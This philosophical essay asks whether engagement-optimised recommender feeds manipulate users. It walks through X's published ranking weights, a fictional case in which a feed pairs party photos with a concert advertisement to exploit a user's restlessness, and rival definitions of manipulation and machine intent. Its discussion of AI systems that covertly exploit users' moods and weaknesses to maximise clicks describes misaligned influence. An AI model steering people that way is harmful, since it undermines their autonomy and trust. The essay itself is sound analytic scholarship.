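# Whether Algorithmic Recommendation Is Manipulation, and What Safeguards It Needs

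## What does a recommender system do, and why would anyone call it manipulation?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what that user will do with them. Such systems pick the next video on a streaming site, the products on an online shop's front page, and the posts at the top of a social media feed. A large platform holds far more items than anyone could look through, so some selection is necessary. For billions of people, a program run by the platform's owner now selects the few dozen items they see first.

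Whether this counts as manipulation is still debated in philosophy and law. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that worries about online influence have driven much of the recent academic interest in manipulation. Nobody has to click on a recommendation, so it seems to be among the mildest forms of influence, and the worry needs some explaining.

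### Where the name comes from

In the early 1990s, users of email lists and online discussion groups had more messages than they could read. In 1992 David Goldberg and three colleagues at Xerox's PARC laboratory presented Tapestry, a system that let readers record their reactions to documents and use other readers' reactions to filter what they received. They called the method collaborative filtering. The phrase now mostly refers to an automated version, which shows each user what similar users liked, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will agree again.

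Several related projects followed, under different names. In 1997 Paul Resnick and Hal Varian, introducing a special section of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, proposed calling them all "recommender systems". They wanted a broader term than "collaborative filtering" because users need not collaborate with one another and the software could suggest interesting items as well as screen out dull ones.

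Alexandru Mateescu, a doctoral student in philosophy, tells this history in 4TU.Ethics' *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026) and thinks the name had consequences. People associate recommending with trust and expertise, so the label presents the software as an adviser and "invites trust rather than scrutiny". Mateescu suggests that "attention governors" or "preference shapers" would have drawn attention to other features of the technology. The name plausibly influences researchers and regulators, who use it. Few users of a feed ever see it, but on X (formerly Twitter) they see a timeline titled "For You", which gives much the same impression.

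### One feed, step by step

X's feed is also unusually easy to examine because the company has published much of its code, first in March 2023 and again in January 2026. In August 2026 it released a much larger version, including the numbers that set how much each kind of user action counts. "For You" is the feed that opens by default, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

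The process starts by gathering candidate posts. In the 2023 version, which Li and Gao (2026) reconstructed in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, each request for the timeline triggered a search for roughly 1,500 of them. About half came from accounts the user followed. The rest came from strangers, and the software found them using the communities the user resembled and the network of connections around the user. A quick, simple statistical model then cut the pool down.

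A large neural network then took in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past behaviour, and estimated the probability that the user would reply to each remaining post, repost it, like it, click through to the author's profile, watch the video, or react against it. The 2026 system does the same job with a transformer, the type of network that also underlies chatbots. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a web article on the current weights, counts about sixty such predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post and whether the user will mute or block its author.

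The network predicts engagement, the general term for recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Someone who engages with a post may also find it true or useful, or be glad afterwards to have seen it, but the network doesn't predict any of those things.

The software then combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. Filters remove material that breaks the platform's rules. In the notes accompanying its code, X also lists advertisements as one of the feed's sources.

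Finally there is learning. What the user does with the feed becomes data for the next round of training. As the philosopher Graff (2025), in *The Right to One’s Own Reasons*, describes it, the model gets a positive signal when a user stays longer, interacts with more content or clicks more advertisements, and otherwise a negative signal that makes it adjust. The data can be very fine-grained. Graff's list for Facebook includes clicks, likes, shares, comments, cursor movements, time spent reading a post and physical location. Companies choose these targets because they go along with profit. (Some systems also learn from effects that build up over many visits, which raises a separate problem about rewarding software for changing its users.)

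Several Slashdot readers objected that outsiders cannot check whether the published code is the code X actually runs. There is some evidence for the 2023 version. Li and Gao ran their reconstruction on 18,884 posts from the 2024 US election and compared the result with the views X had recorded for the same posts. Posts linking to low-credibility sources got 22.1% of the exposure in the reconstruction and 20.6% on the platform. The match was looser for how unevenly exposure was distributed. The top tenth of posts got 82.5% of it in the reconstruction and 98.1% on the platform. This agreement suggests that the general design is right, but the comparison could easily miss a special boost for one account.

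### What the weights do

The score is a weighted sum. For each kind of action, the software multiplies the predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

A simple example has two invented posts and only two kinds of action. Post A is a pleasant photograph that people like and scroll past, and Post B starts arguments.

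| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 10 times a like | Score if both count the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 |

If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10, B scores much higher than A and ranks first. If the weights are equal, A ranks first. B overtakes A once a comment counts for more than one and a half likes. Someone at the company sets these weights, and changing them can reverse the ranking even when the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

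So the weights are a choice about what to promote. Li and Gao similarly distinguish forecasting how users will react from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which they call "a judgment made by the platform". Even with perfect forecasts, someone would still have to decide how many likes a comment is worth.

The invented ratio is also close to real ones. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. By August 2026 it had cut the reply weight to 5.0. The weight of a like was still 0.5, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so the ratio is now ten to one, as in the table. Platforms adjust such numbers often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the company had already updated the 2023 file once since releasing it. The same article welcomed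 the high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested in this tweet", because it gives users some power to teach the system what they don't want.

Changing the weights can leave the feed almost the same. A and B are built to attract opposite kinds of reaction, but real posts that attract one kind probably tend to attract the others too. When Li and Gao put the August 2026 weights into their reconstruction, the posts came out in nearly the same order as under the old ones, with a rank correlation of 0.995 (1 would mean an identical order). Only drastic changes, such as putting all the weight on a single action, produced a substantially different feed. The choice of weights still matters, but the earlier decision to build the score from predicted engagement may matter more.

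### Alice buys two tickets

None of this yet sounds like manipulation. Graff has a story that brings out why people reach for the word.

One evening Alice opens Sharely, a fictional social network. Her timeline is full of photographs of friends at parties and clubs, and as she scrolls she grows dissatisfied with her life, especially with having spent all her recent free evenings at home. Then she sees an advertisement for a ticket seller. She follows the link, notices a concert the next weekend by a band she knows slightly and vaguely enjoys, and invites her friend Brandon. He accepts, and she buys two tickets.

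Sharely's parent company, Telos, makes money when people stay on the site and click on advertisements, so it trains a neural network to increase both. The network has learned from past data that users with profiles like Alice's tend to click on advertisements for late-night events after seeing posts by friends at similar events, especially in the evening. This is why Alice saw the photographs, and why the advertisement appeared when it did.

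Graff simplifies by having one network arrange the whole timeline. Real platforms tend to use separate systems for posts, searches and advertisements, with some settings fixed by hand and others chosen by advertisers. But the story requires only software that learns which arrangements get clicks from which people at which times, and such software is ordinary.

The sequence of what Alice saw is troubling, even though everything on her screen may be true, she could have closed the site at any point, and she may enjoy the concert. The photographs of her friends at parties put her in a certain mood, and the concert advertisement reached her while the mood lasted. The software put the two together because that combination gets clicks, and its training did not depend on whether an evening out was a good idea for her.

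### Words for influence

Philosophers have a stock of terms for the ways one party can affect another's choices, and it helps to try them on Alice.

*Rational persuasion* means offering someone reasons or evidence and leaving them to weigh it. If Brandon wrote that the band was superb live and the tickets were cheap, he would be persuading Alice. *Coercion* means using force, or threats that leave no acceptable alternative, and neither occurs on Sharely. *Deception* means causing someone to believe something false. The advertisement would deceive Alice if it falsely stated that only two tickets were left, but in Graff's story it contains no such claim.

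*Manipulation* is harder to define. It is roughly influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think is wrong, but its exact definition is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with examples involving Irving, who wants Tonya to do something, has run out of arguments, and is unwilling to use force. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the advantages, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment. He might also induce an emotion that makes his preferred choice seem more fitting than it is. That last tactic looks a lot like Alice's evening, with a timeline in Irving's place.

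The resemblance does not settle whether recommendation is manipulation, because the first approximation is too broad. Much influence is neither argument nor threat. If all of it were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, rational persuasion would be the only legitimate way to affect another person, which few people would accept.

The *nudge*, a term from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, is a contested case in between. A nudge is a deliberate, subtle and non-coercive change in how a choice is presented, meant to get people to choose better. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level is nudging. A surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation is also nudging if she mentions the 90% survival rate and leaves out the 10% death rate. Putting a post at the top of a feed is similar to putting food at eye level, but Sharely's arrangement fits the definition badly,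 because a nudge aims at better choices and Telos trains its network for time and clicks.

Every feed must have some order, but that doesn't settle whether a platform may pick a particular order for its effect on the reader. Defenders of nudges argue that something has to go at eye level, so merely choosing what goes there can't be manipulative. A platform could say the same about choosing which post comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into other passengers. He uses this as cover to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for the interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump.

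The remaining term is *personal autonomy*, a person's ability to make their own choices and shape their own life for reasons that are theirs. Graff takes the central idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an autonomous person is "a (part) author of his own life", and draws two conditions from the literature. The person can act on considerations that really count in favour of the action, and their decisions fit their wider projects and commitments. Both conditions come in degrees. Suppose Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Going to one concert instead would hardly matter. But if her evenings depended month after month on the mood her timeline had put her in, a good part of her life would no longer be of her own making, even if she had a passable reason for going out each time.

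Graff thinks the wrong in cases like Alice's is better described as a risk to autonomy than as manipulation. A second version of the story shows part of the reason. Alice has been looking at the same photographs and feels just as restless, but this time, instead of an advertisement appearing, Brandon happens to message her to ask whether she wants to go to the concert. Her judgment is no better than before, yet hardly anyone would say that Brandon manipulated her. He knew nothing about her mood and would have sent the same message if she hadn't been restless.

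## Which accounts of manipulation fit a personalised feed?

Alice is equally restless whether she hears about the concert from an advertisement or from Brandon. If only the advertisement manipulates her, the difference must be in how the influence works on her or in what lies behind it. Philosophers have proposed definitions of both kinds, and whether Sharely is manipulative depends heavily on which definition is right.

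### Getting round her reason

On the simplest account, a manipulator bypasses reason. The influence produces behaviour without any input from the target's deliberation. The usual illustration is subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where a message too brief to notice sends the audience out for a Coke. (The real thing almost certainly works far less well.)

Alice reasons throughout her evening as she recognises the band, thinks of Brandon, waits for his answer and then pays, so this definition doesn't count her as manipulated. But it also excludes nearly every other case. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that none of Irving's tactics would count, because Tonya goes on deliberating while he nags her or makes her feel guilty.

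A looser version counts any influence by non-rational means as manipulation. Sharely qualifies, since its influence came largely through a mood. But so does a gruesome anti-smoking picture that tells smokers nothing new, and so does a candidate who dresses up for a job interview. A defender can reply that fear is a rational response to lung cancer, so the picture does appeal to reason. That seems right, but the reply relies on a distinction between emotions that fit the situation and emotions that don't, and the idea of bypassing reason doesn't provide that distinction.

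### Faulty moods and weak moments

Noggle's own account from 1996 starts from that distinction. Beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to make their states of mind fall short of such standards, and deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a belief. Philosophers often call this the trickery account. Its standard example of a manipulator is Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with baseless suspicion and jealousy.

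Everything on Alice's screen is true, but a timeline full of parties is a lopsided sample of how her friends spent the week, and she could easily conclude that everyone but her is always out. Whether her dissatisfaction is faulty depends on her life. It is apt if she has been lonely for months and has avoided thinking about it, in which case the photographs helped her, but it is out of proportion if she has been happily learning French. The same software showing the same posts could therefore manipulate one user and not another, and nobody could tell which from reading the code.

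Philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine whether an induced state is faulty. Noggle (1996) and the philosopher Claudia Mills hold that the influencer must regard the state as faulty, as Iago does. Sharely's network has no view on whether Alice's mood suits her circumstances, so on their account the charge of manipulation would require someone at Telos who thinks it doesn't, though who or what could hold such an intention is a separate question. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which is easier to apply to software.

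Tactics like nagging are hard cases for the trickery account. A teenager who nags for a new phone needn't make the parent believe or feel anything inappropriate. The parent knows what is going on and buys the phone to get some peace.

One account defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an early version from 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made clear that refusing would upset them. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. Alice's feed doesn't fit this account, because nothing unpleasant happens if she scrolls past a concert. A subscription that is easy to start but laborious to cancel comes closer. Pressure can't be the only means of manipulation, since Iago manipulates Othello without it. Most defenders of the account accept this and claim only that pressure is enough to make an influence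 manipulative, so a feed that exerts none might still manipulate in some other way.

In a 2025 book, Noggle responds by widening the trickery account to say that manipulation works by inducing a *mistake*. Mistakes include weakness of will, or acting against your own better judgement. The parent who buys the phone has judged that the child shouldn't have one, but gives in anyway.

This addition matters more for feeds than for phones. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), the philosophers Jongepier and Klenk admit that one of them installed screen-time warnings but happily dismisses them to keep scrolling, while the other deleted email from their phone but keeps logging back in through the browser. Neither needs to have a false belief or an unsuitable emotion to do this. Both keep doing what they had decided not to do, and they seem to be acting against a second-order desire,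 a desire about their own desires. Under Noggle's newer account, a feed manipulates people if it holds them by causing such lapses. Alice's tickets are different, because in Graff's story she had not resolved to stay in.

The weak point is the claim that pressure always works through weakness of will. Discussing Noggle's earlier view, Jongepier and Klenk observe that pressure often creates a good reason to give in. A parent who buys a child a phone to avoid another month of nagging may not be making a mistake. This is a problem for a theory of all manipulation, but it does less to excuse a feed, because nobody has to keep scrolling to make the pressure stop.

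### Does the influence have to be hidden?

Many people would say Alice's real grievance is that she didn't know what was going on. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) build on this idea in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision.

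Alice can see the posts on her timeline, but she can't see why the feed put these photographs before this advertisement, on this evening, for someone with her profile. She couldn't work that out even by thinking hard about it. The pairing exploits a weakness, her restlessness. So the covert influence account fits her case closely, at least if we set aside who intended the influence.

A feed's influence might be covert even if everybody knows that feeds are personalised, because there are other things users may not know. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists the system's decision procedure, its training, and the fact that a system is operating at all, and finds it unclear which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish between knowing in general that an app steers you and noticing it while you are absorbed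 in the app, which seems to me the more useful distinction here. Alice could know how Sharely makes its money and still not suspect, at nine in the evening, that the arrangement of the page has anything to do with how she feels, so her general knowledge wouldn't help her discount that mood.

Manipulation also seems possible when it isn't hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) collects several cases. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

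A defender of hiddenness could say that Zaire has only the general kind of knowledge and can't observe the advertisements working on her. This has some force, but it doesn't help with Janice, who hears every word and may well know what her father is doing. Carroll and colleagues instead argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But they also report a definition of coercion as narrowing someone's acceptable choices to one, which nobody did to Zaire or Janice.

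Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on such cases. Suppose a car salesman tries to work on a buyer's pride ("imagine what your colleagues would think") and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, the salesman hasn't manipulated anyone. Klenk finds this absurd, because whether the salesman acted manipulatively should depend on what he did, not on whether the buyer happened to guess what he was doing. Defining manipulation as successfully hidden influence would also invite governments to train the public to be more alert instead of acting against manipulators.

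This argument is weaker than the cases, because many verbs work the same way. A liar who fools nobody has deceived nobody, yet we don't conclude that deception is the victim's fault. Defenders of hiddenness can say that the salesman *attempted* to manipulate the buyer, and object to the attempt itself. Klenk replies that Susser and colleagues reject the weaker definition, which counts an attempt at hidden influence as manipulation, but others can adopt it. Janice's father is the bigger problem for the hiddenness view, since he isn't trying to hide anything. Secrecy makes much manipulation easier and is a fair complaint in itself, but it doesn't seem essential to manipulation. If it isn't, an honest label on Alice's advertisement would weaken her complaint but not necessarily end it.

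### From vice to indifference

Nagging and trickery have little in common from the target's side, so some philosophers focus on the manipulator. In a 2003 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, an excess of something that is right in moderation. Manipulative people try to steer others too much, or in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is steering too little, as when a host lets a drunken guest drive home.

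Telos looks bad by this standard because it tries to influence every user at every visit, by whatever arrangement works, for its own revenue. The charge fits the company better than the network, which has no character to criticise. But Baron's description is too broad to serve as a definition. An armed robber also goes too far in influencing others, as does someone who keeps pressing good arguments on a person who has asked them to stop, but neither is a manipulator. A defender can answer that Baron was describing a character trait, and that a definition must also specify the kind of excess. In later work Baron comes close to doing this, describing a manipulator as someone who aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about the means.

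Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, gives a precise version of a similar idea. His indifference account has two conditions. A manipulator uses some method to try to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be to do so. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) explains that he dropped his earlier term, "carelessness", because it suggested someone lazy. Iago, for example, plans with great care but has no interest in whether Othello ends up seeing good reasons.

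A case from Moti Gorin gives this account an advantage over the trickery account. A politician discovers that voters respond to sound arguments for protecting the environment. She doesn't care about the environment, but she uses those arguments and wins. The voters now hold true beliefs for good reasons, so nobody has tricked them. If she manipulated them, it is because she would have used anything that worked. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), compares this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who want you to believe something false, and bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Not everyone will agree that the politician manipulated the voters, since one could think she is merely cynical.

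### The argument that engagement systems manipulate by nature

Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020), applied the account to newsfeeds. With its assumptions written out, the argument goes like this:

1. To steer people towards a behaviour, by a method chosen without regard to whether it reveals reasons for that behaviour, is to manipulate them.
2. A recommender trained for engagement steers users towards certain behaviours, such as clicking and watching.
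3. It selects whatever arrangement it predicts will produce the most of those behaviours. Whether the arrangement reveals a reason makes no difference, except where that changes what users do.
4. So its method is chosen without regard to whether it reveals reasons.
5. So it manipulates its users.

The conclusion doesn't depend on what the feed shows or on whether anyone is better or worse off. Alice's network would have placed the advertisement after the photographs even if the photographs gave her no reason to see that band. Brandon's message is different, assuming he wrote because he thought she would enjoy the evening and wanted her to know about it.

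Strictly speaking, Klenk's 2020 definition is too weak to support step 1. It uses "only if", so it gives a condition that all manipulation must meet, but that other things can meet too. The 2022 paper changes the wording to "if and only if", which makes the condition sufficient as well, as the argument requires.

Step 2 assumes that software has aims. In 2020 Klenk thought states resembling intentions were enough for this, but by 2024 he wrote of a system's function instead. He also acknowledged that few studies had examined what these systems or their designers aim at, and he inferred those aims partly from the companies' business models. X's published code now gives firmer evidence, since its ranking score is mostly a sum of predicted engagement.

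Step 4 rests on Klenk's claim that the aim of maximising a behaviour necessarily "crowds out" the aim of revealing reasons for it, much as nobody can intend both to leave a room and to stay in it. That comparison is too strong, because leaving rules out staying, but the page that gets the most clicks may also be the most informative. Still, when the two pages differ, a system that only maximises clicks will show the one that gets more clicks. This is enough for the argument, but it applies only to systems that have no other objective.

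Klenk's second argument for step 4 is that software works with correlations and can't grasp reasons. It may learn that people between 25 and 30 like to travel without knowing why a particular person should go. This is still a fair description of a network that turns a user's history into a list of probabilities, but it is much less convincing for current language models, which can set out the considerations for and against a trip in detail.

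### What else would count?

Klenk acknowledges that this broad definition covers a lot of ordinary life. His examples of manipulation include an advertising manager who promotes a detergent with video clips showing superior cleaning power, for which there is no evidence. They also include a school board that rearranges its cafeterias so that pupils take healthier food, and a mother who promises her child chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now.

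The detergent example is easy to accept. The bribe is an odd example, because the mother does give Daniel a reason, the chocolate, and tells him about it. Klenk must mean that she doesn't reveal the reasons he already had for going to bed, such as needing sleep. But then an employer who offers wages for dull work is also a manipulator. Elsewhere, Klenk treats mutually beneficial trade as less manipulative than nudging, because a trader has to take account of the other person's reasons, and offering chocolate in return for going to bed looks a lot like a trade. The account would probably be stronger without the bribe example.

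The cafeteria fits the definition because the board wants pupils to eat vegetables and has picked a method that explains nothing to them. Klenk defends the definition by saying that he doesn't use "manipulation" as an accusation. On his account, manipulating someone may be entirely permissible. It is at most slightly flawed, because a method that revealed reasons would have been better if it had worked as well and as safely.

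That position is consistent, but people who call their feed manipulative usually mean to complain about it. If a feed is manipulative only in the sense that placing a salad prominently is, calling it manipulative is not yet a serious complaint, and Klenk's argument needs a further premise to become a criticism. Klenk himself lists overly broad classification among the account's open problems.

A plausible further premise is that the feed is objectionable because it is selected without regard to whether users have reason to act on it. The school board doesn't reveal reasons to the pupils, but it chose the vegetables because the pupils have reason to eat them, and it would move the vegetables if they turned out to be bad for children. By contrast, nothing in the training of Sharely's network depends on whether Alice has any reason to go to the concert, let alone on whether she can see that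 reason. Klenk's definition deliberately covers only the failure to reveal reasons, so it groups the two cases together. Advertising often shows the same disregard for whether people have reason to do what it promotes.

### Could a recommender escape the charge?

Some software does offer reasons. The nutrition app Cronometer emails new customers that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. Klenk allows that this may be a sincere attempt to inform them. But if the company sends the email only because it gets results, it is in the same position as Gorin's politician. The message is manipulative if the designers would have chosen it even if it had revealed no reason to the user. Klenk suggests applying the same test to the push notifications of the meditation app Headspace, though outsiders will rarely know what the designers would have done.

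Building a feed that passes is hard. Suppose Sharely asked its users every week which posts had given them a good reason to do something, and trained the network on their answers. The network would learn to show whatever gets that answer, which might include posts that merely flatter people's existing plans. Steps 2 to 5 would then apply again, with survey answers in place of clicks. They also apply to the "not interested" button on X, because the network predicts only whether a user will press it, even if pressing it expresses a considered judgement.

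A trained system may still avoid being manipulative on this account, because the people running it may care about reasons even if the network is indifferent to them. If Telos chose the survey because it tracked what users had reason to do, checked whether it still did, and replaced it when it stopped, then reasons would help to explain what Alice sees. That would meet the standard in the 2024 version of the account, which concerns what explains the choice of method. A company that kept the survey only while revenue held up would not meet it.

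### Must manipulation do harm?

Alice may love the concert, but that counts in Sharely's favour only if manipulation requires harm. Carroll and colleagues list harm as one of four ingredients that a definition might include, along with incentives, intent and covertness. They also explain how a definition that ignores harm can be too broad. Some researchers propose to count all intentional influence on users as manipulation, which would include a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, since its whole purpose is to change what students believe. A person might even ask a recommender to nudge them towards learning more mathematics.

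The agreed plan is clearly benign, which could be because the learner benefits or because the learner asked for it. Two cases help separate these explanations. In the first, a video site decides its users should know more mathematics and quietly plays on their insecurities until they watch the lessons. One user, who never asked for this, ends up better educated and glad of it. Most people would still think the site had manipulated her. In the second, a user requests the lessons, knows how the site will encourage her, and ends up exhausted and behind at work. The plan has harmed her, but the site hasn't manipulated her. Whether a plan is manipulative therefore seems to depend on consent and openness, and very little on whether the user benefits.

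Examples that don't involve software also suggest that manipulation can be objectionable even when its result is good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle imagines that Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and that Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She is better off, and Irving may have been right to do it, but it would still have been preferable to find another way. Klenk supposes that Desdemona really had been unfaithful, so Iago's scheming gave Othello a true belief. Othello could still complain about how he acquired it.

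Someone might answer that these people are harmed because another party has interfered with their autonomy. Susser and colleagues regard the challenge to autonomy as the deeper harm of online manipulation, beyond any loss of money. If "harm" covers that, then perhaps all manipulation is harmful, even when the outcome is happy. In the everyday sense of leaving someone worse off, harm makes manipulation worse but isn't necessary for it. So whether Alice enjoyed the concert doesn't settle whether the feed manipulated her.

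The agreed plan is also a problem for the indifference account. The program picks exercises because they improve learning, and may disregard whether they reveal any reason to learn. Taken literally, Klenk's definition implies that the program manipulates a student who knowingly signed up for this. Klenk could accept that and call it harmless, as he does with the cafeteria. It would be more natural to add that a method needn't reveal reasons to someone who already knows them and chose the method because of them. That exception wouldn't cover Alice, who hadn't agreed to any such method.

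### How the verdicts compare

Since every account has awkward cases, some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. In a 2025 book described in Noggle's entry, Shlomo Cohen thinks that an influence is more manipulative the more typical features of manipulation it has, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects. He thinks these features are united by the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. Alice's feed has quite a few of them, but Cohen also thinks that manipulation isn't even typically bad, so this wouldn't be enough to condemn the feed.

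Of the six definitions, covert influence and indifference fit the feed best. Each applies because of a different feature of the feed, so a change that answers one charge of manipulation may not answer the other.

| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | Verdict on Alice's feed | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict version) | It produces behaviour without input from deliberation | No | The posts make her buy without thinking about it |
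| Trickery, later mistake (Noggle) | It induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion or, in the 2025 version, weakness of will | Yes, if her dissatisfaction is out of proportion | The mood fits her life, and she breaks no resolution |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | It makes refusal costly, but not so costly as to be coercion | No | Sharely makes it costly to ignore a post or leave the site |
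| Covert influence (Susser and colleagues) | It is hidden and exploits a weakness in how the person decides | Yes, if something like an intention lies behind it | Alice can easily find out why the advertisement followed the photographs |
| Vice (Baron) | It comes from an excessive readiness to steer other people | Probably, but the charge is against Telos | Telos restrains how far, and for what ends, it steers users |
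| Indifference (Klenk) | Whether the method reveals reasons plays no part in the choice of method | Yes | Telos would drop an arrangement that stopped revealing reasons, even if it still got clicks |

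## Can a feed manipulate if nobody intends it to?

Most accounts of manipulation, including the covert influence account and Noggle's original one, require a manipulator with an intention. Graff thinks this makes it hard to call a feed manipulative, because it is unclear who has that intention. Presumably nobody at Telos has heard of Alice or decided to make her restless before showing her an advertisement.

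Recent definitions of manipulation mostly still require intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the manipulator "deliberately" gets round a person's capacity to reason. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, is an exception because it has a separate category for unintentional manipulation. This kind arises from the interaction between the robot's model of the user and its dealings with them, and feedback loops make it worse.

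Simply dropping the requirement has odd results, though. Brandon would then have manipulated Alice merely by writing to her on the wrong evening.

### Does the company intend it?

Telos, the company, is the obvious candidate for having manipulative intentions. Graff first doubts whether companies can have intentions at all, since most philosophers who have analysed group intentions trace them back to the intentions of individual members. On a looser approach, a company intends whatever best explains its decisions and announcements. But companies control their announcements tightly, so the announcements are poor evidence, and Graff thinks the intentions we can safely attribute to a company are too vague to count as manipulative.

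Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen disagree in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's edited volume. They argue that commercial websites and apps are tools of manipulation because businesses design them to get people to do what is profitable. The software needs no intentions of its own, just as a billboard needs none. They quote Google's advice to app makers, "to maximize your revenue, consider multiple monetization models for your app", as an unusually open statement of this aim. They add that the design usually hides the aim by making everything seem to be about the user, as with Netflix's "because you watched" suggestions.

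Graff replies that the Google quotation shows only that Google wants revenue, not how it means to get it. That is a fair criticism, since ordinary businesses want revenue too. But Nys and Engelen could find better evidence in a platform's training targets. Telos trained a network to make people click on advertisements and stay longer, so it wants specific behavior from Alice as well as revenue.

Whether that is enough depends on how much a manipulator must intend. On Baron's later view, a manipulator need only aim to get someone to act a certain way and be reckless about the means, even if they don't think of it as manipulation. Telos plausibly meets this standard, if companies can intend anything. The covert influence account also requires that Telos meant Alice not to notice why the advertisement followed the photographs, which is much harder to show. Nys and Engelen admit that there is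 something paradoxical about trying to prove that a thing is deliberately hidden.

### Does anyone inside it?

Graff objects that looking for a guilty employee may not let us avoid the puzzle about group minds, because a company can produce a result that none of its members foresaw, even though the company as a whole could have foreseen it. One team knows which posts make people dissatisfied and another knows when people click, but nobody puts the two together. People can't intend what they couldn't foresee, so each employee can truthfully deny having intended the result.

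The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson give a more lurid example in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). An imaginary engineer at Instagram builds a system to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, and measures interest by watch time and clicks. After training, the system shows Americans of all political views far-right videos calling for insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, and others are appalled but can't look away. The engineer didn't expect this, and so wasn't trying to manipulate anyone.

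The people running a feed can plead ignorance only until somebody looks at what it promotes, which will happen sooner or later. After that, anyone who keeps it running knows what it does. But knowing about an effect is different from intending it. A dentist knows the drilling will hurt but doesn't drill in order to hurt. Similarly, an employee who reads the report and does nothing may be reckless, which is bad in itself, but it would take more evidence to show that they wanted viewers to be frightened into buying guns.

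### Does the software?

Graff gives little consideration to the idea that the network itself has intentions. That idea is so controversial that critics of platforms shouldn't base their case on it.

Carroll and colleagues use the word "intent" in a less controversial way. They say that a system has intent when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that it has a mind or moral status, and they insist that its designers remain responsible for it. They want to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive to influence people from systems that have such an incentive but don't act on it, perhaps because they had too little data to learn how.

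They collect several attempts to make this precise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended, roughly, if the system performed it, had alternatives, and expected none of them to turn out better by its own model of the world and its own measure of success. Ashton borrows from criminal law. On his most basic definition, a system intends a result if:

1. it could have acted differently;
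2. it can observe whether the result occurs;
3. it foresees that its action will cause the result; and
4. the result benefits it.

Alice's click meets these conditions fairly well. The network could have shown her other things, it receives data on clicks, it predicted this one, and clicks raise its score, though predicting a click isn't quite the same as predicting that its own choice of posts will cause the click. Her restlessness fits less clearly because the network has no direct data on how she feels. It might have formed an internal stand-in for her mood from how she scrolls, or it might have learned only that this sequence of posts gets clicks at nine in the evening. So in this functional sense it may intend the click but not the mood, even though her mood is what made the story troubling.

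Kenton and colleagues offer a test that requires less guesswork about a system's internals. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If photographs of parties stopped making people click on concert advertisements, Sharely's network would still pair the two that evening, and would stop only after more training. The system that adapts is the network together with its ongoing retraining process, which Telos runs.

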